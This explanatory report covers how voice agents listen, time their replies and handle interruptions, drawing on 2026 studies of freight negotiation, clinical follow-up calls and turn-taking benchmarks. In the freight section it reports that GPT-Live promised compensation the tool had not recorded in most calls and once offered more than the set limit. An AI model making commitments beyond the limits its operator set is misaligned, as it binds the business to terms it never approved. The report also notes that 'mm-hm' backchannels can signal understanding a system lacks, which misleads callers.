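# How Voice Agents Should Behave in Live Spoken Conversation

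## How a voice agent listens and speaks

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation with a person in real time, over the telephone or through an app. Some voice agents are general assistants on a phone. Others take restaurant bookings, negotiate freight rates or call patients after an operation. More than 150 million people a week talk to OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to the company's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Dictation only turns speech into text, so the number who hold spoken conversations is lower.

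Nearly every current voice agent relies on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write a reply one fragment at a time. Developers add speech to these models in different ways. A cascaded system chains a speech recogniser, a text model and a speech synthesiser. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without a full text stage in between. A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, which plain cascades and earlier speech-to-speech models could not do. The design determines how much of the caller's speech reaches the part that decides on the reply, and how long the caller waits.

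### Through a cascade

In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) at Freight Technologies, a company that automates freight brokering, played 47 Spanish recordings to three voice agents. In one recording, a trucker negotiating a price in pesos on the phone says, "I was thinking eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred." Two of the agents were cascades, which the team assembled with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit Agents. The third ran on GPT-Live, a full-duplex model from OpenAI.

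The telephone format carries 8,000 samples of sound per second, which removes everything above 4,000 hertz. The recogniser then turns the remaining audio into text, while a separate detector decides whether the caller has finished or only paused (engineers call this endpointing). If recognition goes well, the text keeps the caller's words, but it loses the prosody, which is the pitch, pace, loudness and rhythm of the speech, including details such as a slight hesitation before "no".

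The recogniser dropped the word for "five hundred" from this line in 11 of 13 Pipecat calls and 9 of 13 LiveKit calls. The text model then received a fluent sentence with the wrong price and no sign that a word was missing. Of the 12 cascade replies that showed which figure the agent was using, 11 used eighteen thousand. This is one line from one speaker, and Popoca Moran and colleagues attribute the error to the recogniser and its settings, not to cascades in general. Still, across whole calls, the cascades got about 13 percent of the sums of money wrong, compared with 5 to 6 percent of all words.

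Hippocratic AI, a company whose agents talk with patients by phone, describes the same problem with misheard medicines and swapped digits. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) argue that many apparent errors of reasoning are errors of input. The company's own figures support this. Adding more than thirty models to supervise the main one cut medication errors from 3.1 to 0.01 percent, but the error rate in recognising medical speech stayed at 7.3 percent. Later stages can detect a suspicious word and ask the caller about it, but they cannot recover sound that the recogniser has discarded.

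Next, the text model reads the transcript, its instructions and the conversation so far, and writes a reply. It may first call a tool, such as a booking system or a function that checks a price. The synthesiser starts speaking as soon as the model has written the first words. It works only from the text of the reply and its voice settings, so how the caller sounded doesn't affect the tone of the answer unless the developer adds a separate signal.

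A cascade does preserve readable text between its stages. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends the design to anyone who wants to run policy checks before the text model responds and to generate speech only after the system has reached an approved answer.

### One model for sound

A speech-to-speech model doesn't have that checkpoint. The trucker's sentence goes in as audio, hesitation included, and a spoken reply comes out. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way before GPT-Live replaced it as the default. Because no stage reduces the caller's speech to text, tone and timing can in principle affect the answer, though a given model may not use them well. Developers also can't observe or tune the model's internal stages, as Popoca Moran and colleagues point out.

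Advanced Voice Mode still took turns, waiting for silence before it answered. OpenAI acknowledges that it could mistake a brief pause or some background noise for the end of a turn. With the trucker, it would respond to "eighteen thousand" just as the correction arrived.

Full-duplex models don't take fixed turns. GPT-Live processes incoming sound while it produces its own, and many times per second it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. When the trucker pauses, it can stay silent or offer a backchannel, a short "mm-hm" that shows attention without asking for the turn. If it has already begun to answer, it still receives the correction. In the freight experiment, GPT-Live used the corrected price in all seven replies that revealed a figure.

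Full-duplex design is older than GPT-Live. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, in the newsletter The Batch, traces it to Moshi, a 2024 model from the laboratory Kyutai. The design doesn't strictly require a single model. *Voice-Light* (2026) describes a full-duplex cascade that drafts replies before confirming that the caller has finished.

### The latency budget

Latency here means the delay between the end of one party's speech and the start of the other's reply. Human conversation sets a high standard because people reply so quickly. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) timed answers to yes/no questions in video recordings of natural talk in ten languages. The mean gap was 208 milliseconds overall and ranged from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*.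 The median was 100 milliseconds, according to a passage from the study quoted in Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets*.

Those figures depend on the method. For English, *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) lists an average of 236 milliseconds from the ten-language study but 410 to 480 from others. A Language Log analysis of recorded American telephone calls, which counted every change of speaker, found medians of 30 milliseconds between women and 130 between men. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages that found an average of 59 milliseconds. A fifth of a second is a reasonable round number for the typical gap, with a lot of spread on both sides.

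People can't compose a sentence in a fifth of a second. Retrieving and preparing a single word takes more than 600 milliseconds, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, so people start planning their reply while the other person is still talking. A plain cascade starts preparing its reply only after the caller stops talking, and each stage then adds delay.

The first column of the table gives the starting latency targets in *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025) by Twilio, a company that connects software to the telephone network. The second column gives the median latencies that *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports for a working cascade.

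| Step | Target for a new phone agent (ms) | Median in a test system (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's device to the platform, with buffering and decoding | 95 | not counted |
| Speech recognition | 350 | 402 |
| Text model, to the first fragment of its reply | 375 | 457 |
| Synthesis, to the first sound | 100 | 221 |
| Hops between services and the way back to the caller | about 195 | not counted |
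| Whole delay | 1,115 | 958 |

The 958 is a median of estimated totals, so it may not equal the sum of the medians above it. Drafting a reply ahead of time can shorten the delay. *Voice-Light* reports a median of 758 milliseconds over 36 turns, but it tested with a single operator and measured only until the first audio left the server.

A voice agent's measured latency depends heavily on where the timing starts and stops. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured from the caller's side and found median waits of 2.6 seconds for Pipecat, 3.1 for LiveKit and 2.4 for GPT-Live. Even the shortest is roughly twelve times the human average. The two frameworks' own metrics understated the wait by 9 and 22 percent. OpenAI publishes a turn-taking latency of about 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, and the model's internal timestamps agreed with it. But those timestamps leave out the audio's trip through the network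 and OpenAI's service, which took almost 1.4 seconds more. None of these calls crossed a real telephone network, which would have added further delay. A tool call added another 0.9 to 1.1 seconds in every design, more than any difference between the designs.

Developers often shorten the delay before a voice agent replies by making the text model reason less. In *When Patients Cut In*, Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026) studied the text models behind clinical phone agents and treated about one second as the practical limit for producing the first fragment of a reply. They switched reasoning off in all four models they tested, because a model that reasons first can take several seconds to begin. A caller may therefore get a less careful answer than someone who types the same question.

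### GPT-Live: one model talks, another thinks

To get around this trade-off, OpenAI split the work between two models. GPT-Live, launched on 8 July 2026, runs the conversation and passes harder questions to a stronger text model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this delegation. The Batch reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-Live-1 at its high reasoning setting answered 75.2 percent of a set of difficult web-search questions, against 0.7 percent for its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. Human raters preferred GPT-Live-1's conversation 75.7 percent of the time. OpenAI compared the model only with that predecessor, and the very large gain on web search came from work that the text model does.

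Suppose a caller asks whether an order has shipped. OpenAI's developer documentation sets out what follows:

1. GPT-Live signals that it needs help. It can go on talking in the meantime ("let me check").
2. The backend model receives the context of the conversation, either from OpenAI's service or from the developer's own application.
3. The backend looks up the order and returns text. The developer can mark a result as something to say aloud or as background for later replies.
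4. GPT-Live puts the result into its own words.

So a text stage returns at the point where the difficult decisions happen. When a developer's application supplies the context, it works from transcripts, which OpenAI warns may contain mistakes, and it doesn't receive the sound of the caller's voice. Because the last step paraphrases, a developer cannot count on the caller hearing approved wording intact. The speech and the backend can also fall out of sync. If the caller interrupts, the speech may stop while the backend continues with the booking.

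The front model can also speak before it has the information it needs. In the freight experiment, GPT-Live began speaking before the tool returned its result in 65 percent of the replies that depended on a price or compensation check. Often this early speech is harmless filler. But in 61 of 77 calls GPT-Live promised at least one piece of compensation that the tool had not recorded (the cascades did so in 16 and 20 calls), and once it offered 24,000 pesos when the limit was 21,000. Popoca Moran and colleagues ran no statistical test on these counts, and they paired GPT-Live with a small, older backend, gpt-4.1-mini. A better backend might help, but it would not by itself stop the front model from speaking too soon.

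OpenAI opened the model to developers on 10 September 2026, charging five cents a minute for the voice layer (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). Developers choose the backend, which may come from another company, and pay for it separately. The release also added telephone support. According to OpenAI's telephony guide, an application can accept, reject, transfer or end an incoming call, and organisations with the feature enabled can place outgoing calls of up to two hours. A successor, GPT-Live-1.1, followed on 19 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務*, 2026).

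### Four uses

The same software can have very different relationships to the people who hear it. With a personal assistant such as ChatGPT Voice, the listener opened the app, knows what it is, and is the person the agent works for.

An agent that answers a business's phone works for the business. Yelp Host, for example, uses GPT-Live to take reservations and food orders. The caller chose to call the restaurant but may not have expected a machine to answer.

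When an agent calls someone for a business, that person has not chosen to have the conversation. For example, Freight Technologies designed its agent to phone a trucking company if half an hour of negotiation over WhatsApp produces no deal. Ellis and colleagues studied an agent that calls patients after cataract surgery.

In the remaining use, an agent calls a business for a user, say to book a table or move an appointment. The listener is an employee at work, and the user is usually not on the line to correct a mistake.

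OpenAI's outgoing-call function takes the same inputs, a phone number and a set of instructions, whoever the call is for. Rules about consent and disclosure (telling a person that they are talking to an AI) therefore have to depend on who is calling whom, and on whose behalf.

### What text safeguards take for granted

A text guardrail, often a second model, checks a user's message or a draft reply and then passes, blocks or changes it. It relies on conditions so common in text conversations that designers rarely state them.

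The language model needs a finished message to respond to, but speech has no explicit signal that a message is finished. OpenAI cautions developers that a fragment of transcript is not a complete turn. When a trucker states a price, for example, the transcript may show the wrong figure until the last words arrive. Speech synthesis begins with the first fragments of the agent's reply, so the caller may also hear the start of a sentence before the model has generated the end.

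Checking each reply also takes time. Twilio observes that people will wait a few seconds for a chat reply and may even take the delay as a sign of work in progress. On a call, a check that held each reply for 400 milliseconds would take longer than Twilio's latency budget allows for the text model. Developers can run the check while the agent speaks, as OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes, but then the caller may hear part of a bad sentence before the check finishes.

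A caller can't scroll back to check a dose or a deadline as a reader can. They have to rely on memory, and a passing lorry can drown out a number. The backend may record an answer as complete even if the caller didn't hear it. If the caller needs to keep a detail, the agent has to repeat it or the developer has to send it in writing.

Finally, a text filter works only from the words, so it misses meaning carried by the caller's voice. Mukherjee and colleagues list hesitation, breath and signs of distress among the cues that live calls contain but curated test data rarely does. A caller who says "ok" while the agent is talking may be accepting an offer or only showing that they are listening, and the transcript is the same in both cases. Popoca Moran and colleagues tested overlapping speech in 30 cascade calls, and in 5 of them the agent registered a deal straight after such a sound.

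## Deciding when to speak and when to wait

In 1974 Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson published an account of how people take turns in conversation, and researchers still build on it. Points at which the speaker may legitimately change are known as transition-relevance places. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rules. The current speaker may choose who speaks next, for instance by asking that person a question. If the speaker chooses nobody, a listener may start speaking. If no listener does, the current speaker may continue.

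The last rule makes endpointing hard. A caller who stops at a possible end may be finished or about to continue, and the silence sounds the same either way. The rule about listeners creates a separate problem, because an agent should sometimes speak when nobody has asked it to.

### Waiting for silence

The simplest endpointing method is a timer. A voice activity detector labels each fraction of a second as speech or not speech. The timer starts when speech stops and resets if the caller resumes. If it reaches a fixed limit, the agent treats the turn as over.

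In *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent that replies after a fixed silence would interrupt people, and how long it would make them wait. They took six video calls between Turkish speakers, just under two hours in all, and marked 578 turn ends and 633 pauses after which the same person went on talking. The median pause lasted half a second, and a half-second timer would have cut in on 297 of them, or 47 percent. To cut in on no more than 10 percent, the timer has to wait 1.38 seconds at every turn end, even when the speaker has obviously finished.

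Over 20 caller turns, the silence totals 27.6 seconds, not counting the time the agent needs to compose and speak its replies. The agent would still interrupt the caller about twice, since the recordings contain slightly more pauses than turns.

### Reading the words

Many current agents therefore use a short timer and a long one. After a brief silence, a small language model reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the turn is complete. If the estimate passes a threshold, the agent replies. Otherwise it waits for the caller to resume or for the long timer to run out.

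Text models helped surprisingly little in the Turkish recordings. At the same 10 percent interruption rate, the best one saved 0.097 seconds per turn, or about two seconds over 20 turns. Bayrak and colleagues explain that people often pause after a complete clause and then add another, so the words before the pause already look finished. Four simple timing measurements, such as how long the turn had lasted, separated turn ends from pauses about as well as the words did, and combining the two worked better than either alone. The saving may differ elsewhere, because the sample had only six speakers of one language and much of the evidence that a Turkish sentence is complete is in the suffixes of its last word.

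A detector can also wait too long. Popoca Moran and colleagues report that in the freight calls, LiveKit's end-of-turn detector wrongly classified 31 percent of the truckers' replies as unfinished. It then waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds instead of the usual 0.6.

### Predicting from sound

Prosody can help show whether a speaker has finished or is only pausing when the words alone don't. *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training* (2026) describes detectors that score every short frame of audio and learn from prosody not to treat a hesitation or an "um" as the end of a turn. They need to be trained on recordings of real conversation, because recordings of single sentences with no second speaker contain no turn-taking.

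Voice activity projection (VAP) continuously forecasts whether each speaker will be talking over the next moments. It signals a turn end when the current speaker's chance of continuing drops, without waiting for silence. An agent can use such a forecast to start preparing its reply early. *Voice Agents: From Auditory Intelligence to Auditory Agency* (2026) cites a system that predicted turn ends up to 2.56 seconds ahead. This shortened the average delay by about half a second but required 28.4 percent more computation for speculative work.

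### TurnBench

*TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 systems on the same conversations. The team, led from the voice company Sesame, recorded 106 voice actors in pairs, producing 154 dialogues that total about 30 hours. The dialogues covered six types of conversation, from casual chat to argument and instruction. Three people labelled every stretch of speech, and the team kept the labels on which at least two agreed.

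A system scored a hit if it signalled the end of a turn no later than three seconds after the turn ended. It scored a false alarm if it signalled an end during a pause in the middle of a turn. Where a system had an adjustable threshold, the team used a separate set of dialogues to choose the setting that caught the most turn ends while keeping false alarms at or below 10 percent.

| System | Turn ends caught | False alarms at pauses | Median delay (ms) |
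|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 |
| OpenAI, silence and meaning | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 |
| SmartTurn v3 (used by Pipecat) | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1,017 |
| VAP | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 |
| Gemini 3.1 Live (full conversation model) | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 |

The two OpenAI rows come from the same product with different endpointing settings, so changing that one option swaps frequent interruptions for frequent long waits. VAP did best overall, but it still missed about 15 percent of turn ends, or about three in a 20-turn call, so the agent would need a fallback timer. Gemini's delay includes the time it took to produce a reply. The team trained some of the research systems on matching data but used the commercial ones as supplied, which may have given the research systems an advantage.

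People do this much faster. Excluding outright interruptions, the next speaker in these dialogues started a median of 151 milliseconds before the current turn ended. No system came close to that speed without a very large number of false alarms.

TurnBench also tested whether systems could recognise a listener interrupting to take the floor. VAP caught 94.5 percent of these interruptions, with false alarms on 10.7 percent of backchannels and stray noises, but its median delay was 994 milliseconds. OpenAI's silence-only detector took 184 milliseconds but gave false alarms on 46 percent of the backchannels and noises. An interruption at first sounds like a backchannel, so a fast detector has to respond before the two can be told apart. All the recordings are of two people speaking English in a studio, and every figure would probably be worse over a telephone line.

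### The right delay depends on the speaker

In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) dispute TurnBench's treatment of every turn end as a moment to respond. They labelled 9,728 moments in conversation by what the speaker seemed to want, then compared eleven systems with the timing of human listeners. People replied within a second 78 percent of the time when the speaker wanted an immediate answer, 12 percent when the question called for reflection, and 7 percent when it was rhetorical. Moshi, the early full-duplex model, replied within a second at least 95 percent of the time in all three situations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best system scored 0.47 and people scored 0.86.

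### When the agent ought to cut in

An agent tuned never to interrupt will also stay quiet while a caller describes mixing two dangerous cleaning products. Peng and colleagues tested whether full-duplex models ever speak up because of what they hear. They wrote 40 monologues on everyday topics and recorded each in ten versions with synthetic voices. The versions differed in only one utterance, which could be neutral, a direct question, a false claim, a mention of an imminent dangerous action and so on. The speaker then kept talking. The team shortened the gaps between words to at most 0.12 seconds so that a model that spoke up couldn't just be reacting to a pause.

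False claims and hazards had little effect on whether PersonaPlex, a model built on Moshi, started speaking. It started within four seconds in 10 percent of neutral trials, 7 percent of trials with a false claim and 16 percent of trials with a hazard. A direct question raised the figure to 34 percent, and a silence of 1.5 seconds raised it to 83 percent.

The rates barely changed when the speaker first asked the models to interrupt straight away if anything was wrong or unsafe. In a further experiment, the speaker stopped for ten seconds to give the models an opening. PersonaPlex now replied almost every time, but only 15 percent of its replies to false claims challenged the claim, and only 7 percent of its replies to hazards gave a warning. Moshi did no better. Better endpointing would not fix this, because the models had a chance to speak and talked about something else. The experiment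 doesn't settle whether they missed the problem or noticed it and carried on anyway.

Those models are open research systems. *DUPLEXACT* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes four commercial ones in a benchmark of eight conversational actions, including interrupting for safety. A language model wrote scenes in which a speaker describes a household hazard, such as a cooking fire or carbon monoxide, or a driving hazard, such as typing an address at the wheel. Synthetic voices with varied accents read the scenes aloud. To pass the first stage, a model had to say more than three words, starting at least a second before the speaker finished. To pass the second, it had to name the danger and explain it or say what to do instead.

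Each model faced about 200 safety scenes. GPT-Realtime-2.1 interrupted in 12, Qwen3.5-Omni in one, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice in none. The published percentages imply that none of the 13 interruptions passed the second stage. At least half of GPT-Realtime-2.1's interruptions came nearly two seconds or more before the danger was recognisable, so they can't have been reactions to it. The same four models stayed quiet in 89 to almost 100 percent of the trials where they were supposed to wait, so they have learned to wait, but they also do so in emergencies.

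Instructions don't reliably help. In *INSTRUCT-FD*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) told six systems in plain language when to interrupt, and the systems complied in 2 to 12 percent of cases. Gemini never complied in cases involving dangerous beliefs or factual errors. People given the same kinds of turn-taking instructions chose the right action in 90 percent of cases overall, so the task was clear. None of these three studies tested GPT-Live.

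### Who gets cut off

A timer set for typical pauses works worst for people who pause longer. Lea and colleagues (2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter and analysed recordings from 91, according to *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026). Retuning the endpointing, which determines when a speaker has finished, reduced premature cut-offs by 79 percent.

People with dementia also need to pause mid-sentence to plan what comes next, and *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, cites evidence that turn-taking software mistakes those pauses for the end of the turn.

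Newer models still interrupt users. In tests on hesitant, self-correcting speech, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) found that GPT-Realtime interrupted users in 13.5 percent of turns, Grok in 25.5 percent and Ultravox in 47.9 percent. These results make the commercial models' near-perfect waiting scores in DuplexAct look less reassuring, because the pauses in that benchmark lasted at most a second.

The evidence on age and accent is thinner. Shamsaie and Modarressi found that their best system scored 0.07 lower with Indian-English speakers than with North Americans, and its score differed by 0.05 between age bands, while human listeners did about equally well with every group. Second-language speakers may well pause longer to find words, but these studies don't isolate them. The Indian-English result is only indirect evidence about them, because many Indian-English speakers have used English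 since childhood.

One remedy is for the agent to adapt to each caller's timing, as people do. Shamsaie and Modarressi gave each system a profile of the speaker's usual timing, but the systems' behaviour hardly changed when they swapped in the profile of someone with opposite habits. So for now the developer has to build the adjustment, for example by lengthening the timer for the rest of a call once the agent has cut the caller off. A caller should also be able to ask for more time without giving a reason, because software can't reliably spot who needs it. *Cripping AI* (2026) points out that some people who stutter sound fluent because they replace every word they block on.

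### When to wait and when to interrupt

An agent can decide when to reply by comparing the expected harm of speaking now with that of waiting a little longer. Let *p* be the probability that the caller has finished, *I* the harm of cutting them off, and *D* the harm of making them wait after they have finished. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *I* for speaking now and *p* × *D* for waiting, so the agent should speak when *p* is greater than *I* / (*I* + *D*). If cutting the caller off is nine times as bad as a short extra wait, the agent should speak only when it is more than 90 percent sure that the caller has finished.

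A single threshold for a whole call is therefore a mistake, because *I* changes with what the caller is doing. It is low after a yes/no question but high while the caller reads out a policy number, describes a symptom or corrects a price, because interrupting then can leave the agent acting on incomplete information. Current systems handle this poorly. When Tang and colleagues told Gemini to listen silently while a user dictated something like a phone number in chunks, it did so in only a third of cases.

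An agent needs a stronger reason to interrupt a caller than to reply to one. It should cut in when harm could occur before the caller finishes, as with a driver who is reaching for a phone. Most factual errors can wait for the next transition-relevance place, a point where the other party could naturally start speaking. People generally prefer to correct themselves, and the trucker who said "eighteen thousand" corrected the figure within a second or two. Tutoring is a reasonable exception, because a student may build an explanation on an early mistake. On a counselling line, an agent should be more reluctant to interrupt with corrections.

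An agent that interrupts with a warning should also expect the caller to miss its first few words, and should name the danger again once the caller has stopped speaking. In the TurnBench dialogues, people who gave way to an interruption kept speaking for a median of 1.5 seconds after it began. Given the test results, a developer whose callers may be in danger can't leave the decision to speak to the conversational model. They need a separate detector that can make the agent speak, and a warning worded in advance.

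### For and against "mm-hm"

Backchannels are a normal part of human listening. The TurnBench speakers produced about four a minute, and Shamsaie and Modarressi found that when a speaker invited one, listeners gave it while the speaker was still talking 63 percent of the time. On the phone a caller can't see a nod, so an agent that stays silent through a long story may seem to have dropped the call. Developers have some control over this behaviour. In Tang and colleagues' test, an instruction raised Gemini's backchannel score from 7.5 to 50 percent. Gemini did best when the user asked outright whether it was following, and poorly when the user paused in the middle of an emotional story.

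The main objection to backchannelling is that "mm-hm" implies understanding that the system may not have. Raon-SpeechChat, a model trained specifically to backchannel, did so appropriately in 31 percent of Dong and colleagues' trials, far more than any other model. But in more than half of those cases, what it said later didn't fit the understanding or attitude it had signalled. Systems also get the timing and length of these responses wrong. Where people responded for about one second, the systems that Shamsaie and Modarressi tested typically talked for more than eight, which takes the turn away from the caller. A human-sounding murmur may also strengthen a caller's belief that a person is listening.

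These objections apply more to particular uses of backchannels than to backchannels in general. A neutral "mm-hm" is reasonable when a caller is telling a long story or has just asked whether the agent is still there. "Right" and "yes" are riskier, because a trucker who has just named a price could hear either one as acceptance. While a caller is giving a price, a dose or their consent, the agent should stay silent and then read the detail back.

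## What happens to a message that is interrupted

When a caller talks over an agent, which engineers call barge-in, the agent may have generated three sentences but played only one. The language model's only information about the call is the record that the system gives it before each reply. If that record is wrong about what the caller heard, the agent can skip a warning or act as if the caller had agreed to something they hadn't.

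### From barge-in to the next reply

Suppose an agent is telling a patient how to take a painkiller: "Take one naproxen tablet twice a day with food. Don't take ibuprofen as well, because the two together can cause stomach bleeding." Just after "with food", the patient asks, "Can I drive on these?" In a cascade, the following should happen:

1. The detector notices the patient's voice. By default, Pipecat reacts to 0.2 seconds of speech and LiveKit to 0.5 seconds, and neither requires a minimum number of words, according to Popoca Moran and colleagues.
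2. The system stops talking. As Pipecat's *Interruptions* describes, the framework cancels the text model's unfinished reply and the synthesiser's pending work. It also cancels any tool call that the developer has marked as cancellable.
3. The system throws away unplayed audio. Speech synthesis runs faster than playback, so the ibuprofen warning may already be waiting in a queue.
4. The system corrects the record so that the agent's message ends where the patient cut it off.
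5. The text model receives the corrected record and the patient's question, and writes a new reply. Nothing in this process makes it go back to the warning.

The fourth step is difficult because the system has to work out which word was playing when the sound stopped. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, a guide to its speech-to-speech models, explains that on telephone calls the server tracks how much audio has played and removes the rest. With some other connections, the developer's application has to stop the playback, note the position and report it. Even then the model can't align sound and text precisely, so OpenAI deletes the transcript instead of trimming it to the last word heard. LiveKit estimates how much of the text has played, but according to a community thread titled *Chat context contains text that wasn't spoken due to interruption*, the estimate can be off by a word or two,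 especially in languages other than English.

Full-duplex designs can handle interruptions inside the models. *VoiceChat-TTS* (Casanova, Kim et al., 2026) describes a synthesiser that stops mid-sentence when it receives a special token, then produces silence until more text arrives. If a full-duplex model doesn't stop in time, the caller's words can disrupt the model's sentence. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (Lu, Chen et al., 2026) compares two ways of feeding in the caller's speech. Merging it with the model's own output gave better answers to spoken questions than keeping the two separate, but made incoherent sentences more likely after a missed interruption.

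### Words that the caller never heard

When a user interrupts a voice agent, the transcript can easily include words the agent never spoke aloud. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a developer describes asking a demonstration agent for its thoughts on democracy in Ancient Greece and interrupting almost immediately. The transcript ran past the point where the audio had stopped, and the agent's next remark could seem disjointed as a result.

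In the freight experiment, the same kind of error led the agent to close a deal. Popoca Moran and colleagues describe a Pipecat call in which the trucker had asked for 18,000 pesos, but the recogniser dropped the figure. The agent began, in Spanish, "Carlos, I can raise the offer to sixteen..." and the trucker said "Ok" over it. The log contained the agent's whole message, including a closing question about whether they agreed on the amount and conditions. The "Ok" came straight after that question, so acceptance was the natural reading of the text the model received. About three seconds after the "Ok" began, the agent registered a deal at 16,500 pesos and then hung up.

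Pipecat's documentation describes the opposite behaviour, in which only words that were played should enter the record. Popoca Moran and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Developers should therefore interrupt their own agent in testing and compare its record with an audio recording of the call. The record's accuracy also matters after the call, because a company that checked only the log in a dispute would conclude that the trucker had agreed.

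### Three agents, one missing warning

Consider how three different agents would treat the patient who asked about driving.

If an agent records everything it generated, its transcript includes the ibuprofen warning even though the patient never heard it. The instructions appear complete, so the agent answers the question about driving and moves on. If the patient later mentions a headache, the agent may refer to the warning as though the patient had heard it. A nurse reviewing the transcript wouldn't notice the problem either, because the full warning is there.

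If the agent records what was played, the recorded message ends at "with food". The text model can tell that the warning is missing only if it compares the record with what it was supposed to cover. The developer can make this easier by using a speech service like the one in Deepgram's *interrupt handling* guide, which can report both the text that played and the text that remained, so the application can return the missing warning to the model.

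A caller may not have heard everything that played. The freight agents took a median of 0.3 to 1.2 seconds to stop after the caller started talking. At about 2.5 words per second, they spoke one to three words over the caller.

An agent that asks for confirmation keeps the warning on a list until the patient's answer shows that it got through. The agent answers the question about driving and then adds, "It's important that you don't take ibuprofen with these. Which painkiller do you need to avoid?" This design adds an exchange, but it is the only one of the three that can detect a bad line or a distracted patient.

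### Clinical advice after an interruption

An accurate record of an interrupted message does not ensure that an agent will recover the part that was cut off. In August 2026, Ellis and colleagues, from the clinical voice company Ufonia and Newcastle University, published a test of whether text models recover advice lost to an interruption. They used text to simulate follow-up calls after cataract surgery. One program decided when the patient should interrupt, a second chose the word at which to cut the agent's message, and a third wrote the patient's words. The model being tested saw only the part of its message before the cut, so it had an accurate record of what it had said.

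The study consisted of 1,360 trials on four small, fast models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model went through 30 trials with an interruption and 30 without in each of four situations. The other 400 trials tested changes to the agent's instructions and to the patient's wording. The table shows the share of interrupted trials in which the model never finished asking the required question or left out part of the required advice.

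| What the agent was saying, and how the patient cut in | Haiku | Gemini | GPT | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about eye redness; "no" before it ended | 40% | 83% | 77% | 37% |
| Question about eye redness; patient raised another symptom | 0% | 23% | 50% | 30% |
| Advice on light sensitivity; "okay, thanks" after the first part | 23% | 73% | 100% | 83% |
| Advice on light sensitivity; patient changed the subject | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

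Without interruptions, failure rates were at or near zero, and the highest was Llama's 13 percent on the light-sensitivity advice.

That advice had three parts: some sensitivity is normal, significant pain in bright light or a red and painful eye needs assessment, and sunglasses help in mild cases. A trial counted as a failure if any part was missing, so a 100 percent failure rate doesn't mean patients got no advice. But the answer opened with the reassurance, so a patient who said "okay, thanks" early would hear that some sensitivity is normal and miss the symptoms that need assessment.

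The results for the redness question are harder to interpret. Ellis and colleagues counted a cut-off question as not asked, even where the patient had guessed it and correctly answered "no". A nurse might well accept that answer, but the agent would be taking a risk because it can't tell whether the patient was answering the question it meant to ask.

Telling the models to resume after an interruption barely helped. Ellis and colleagues repeated the change-of-subject test with this instruction in the prompt, and three of the models still failed all ten trials, while Gemini failed nine.

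Whether the patient apologised made more difference. When the patient said "sorry to interrupt" before raising another symptom, Gemini's failure rate on the redness question fell from 67 percent to zero, but GPT's rose from 60 to 77 percent. With the defensive prompt, an apology cut failures on the light-sensitivity advice by 60 percentage points for Haiku and 50 for Gemini, and had little or no effect on the other two models. Those figures come from only ten trials each. Even so, a patient should hear a safety warning whether or not they apologise.

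The worst case is probably uncommon. Ellis and colleagues also reviewed 35 real calls from a deployed agent and found 27 overlaps in safety-critical parts of the conversation, across 20 calls. In 17 of these overlaps, the patient responded after the agent had completed one part of a longer message. Patients interrupted to redirect or correct the agent in only three, and only two happened while the agent was answering a patient's question. The simulation is also limited to one kind of appointment, in English, without the sound of real speech. Larger models might do better, but the study didn't test any.

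### Getting back to the task

Models look considerably better when tested on whether they return to the task. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 45 synthetic service calls with 428 interruptions in total, including relevant remarks, corrections, changes of subject, impatience, objections and backchannels. The team, from the voice company Boson AI, gave 27 model configurations the conversation up to each interruption and asked for the next reply.

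A language model then compared each reply's progress on the task with that of an older model, GPT-4o Audio. It also checked whether the reply met all of two to four specific requirements, such as not repeating what the caller had already heard. GPT Realtime 2 won 73 percent of the comparisons but met all the requirements only 62 percent of the time. The highest rate for meeting them all was 70 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on. Human raters agreed with the scoring model about three-quarters of the time, which is about as often as they agreed with each other, so small differences between models mean little.

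The commercial models passed 65 to 90 percent of cases in which the caller changed the subject, while every model in the cataract study failed every such trial on the light-sensitivity advice. The two tests have different standards. Salimi and colleagues required the agent to deal with the new topic and steer back to the procedure, whereas Ellis and colleagues required every piece of advice to reach the patient. An agent that returned to the procedure but omitted a warning could therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

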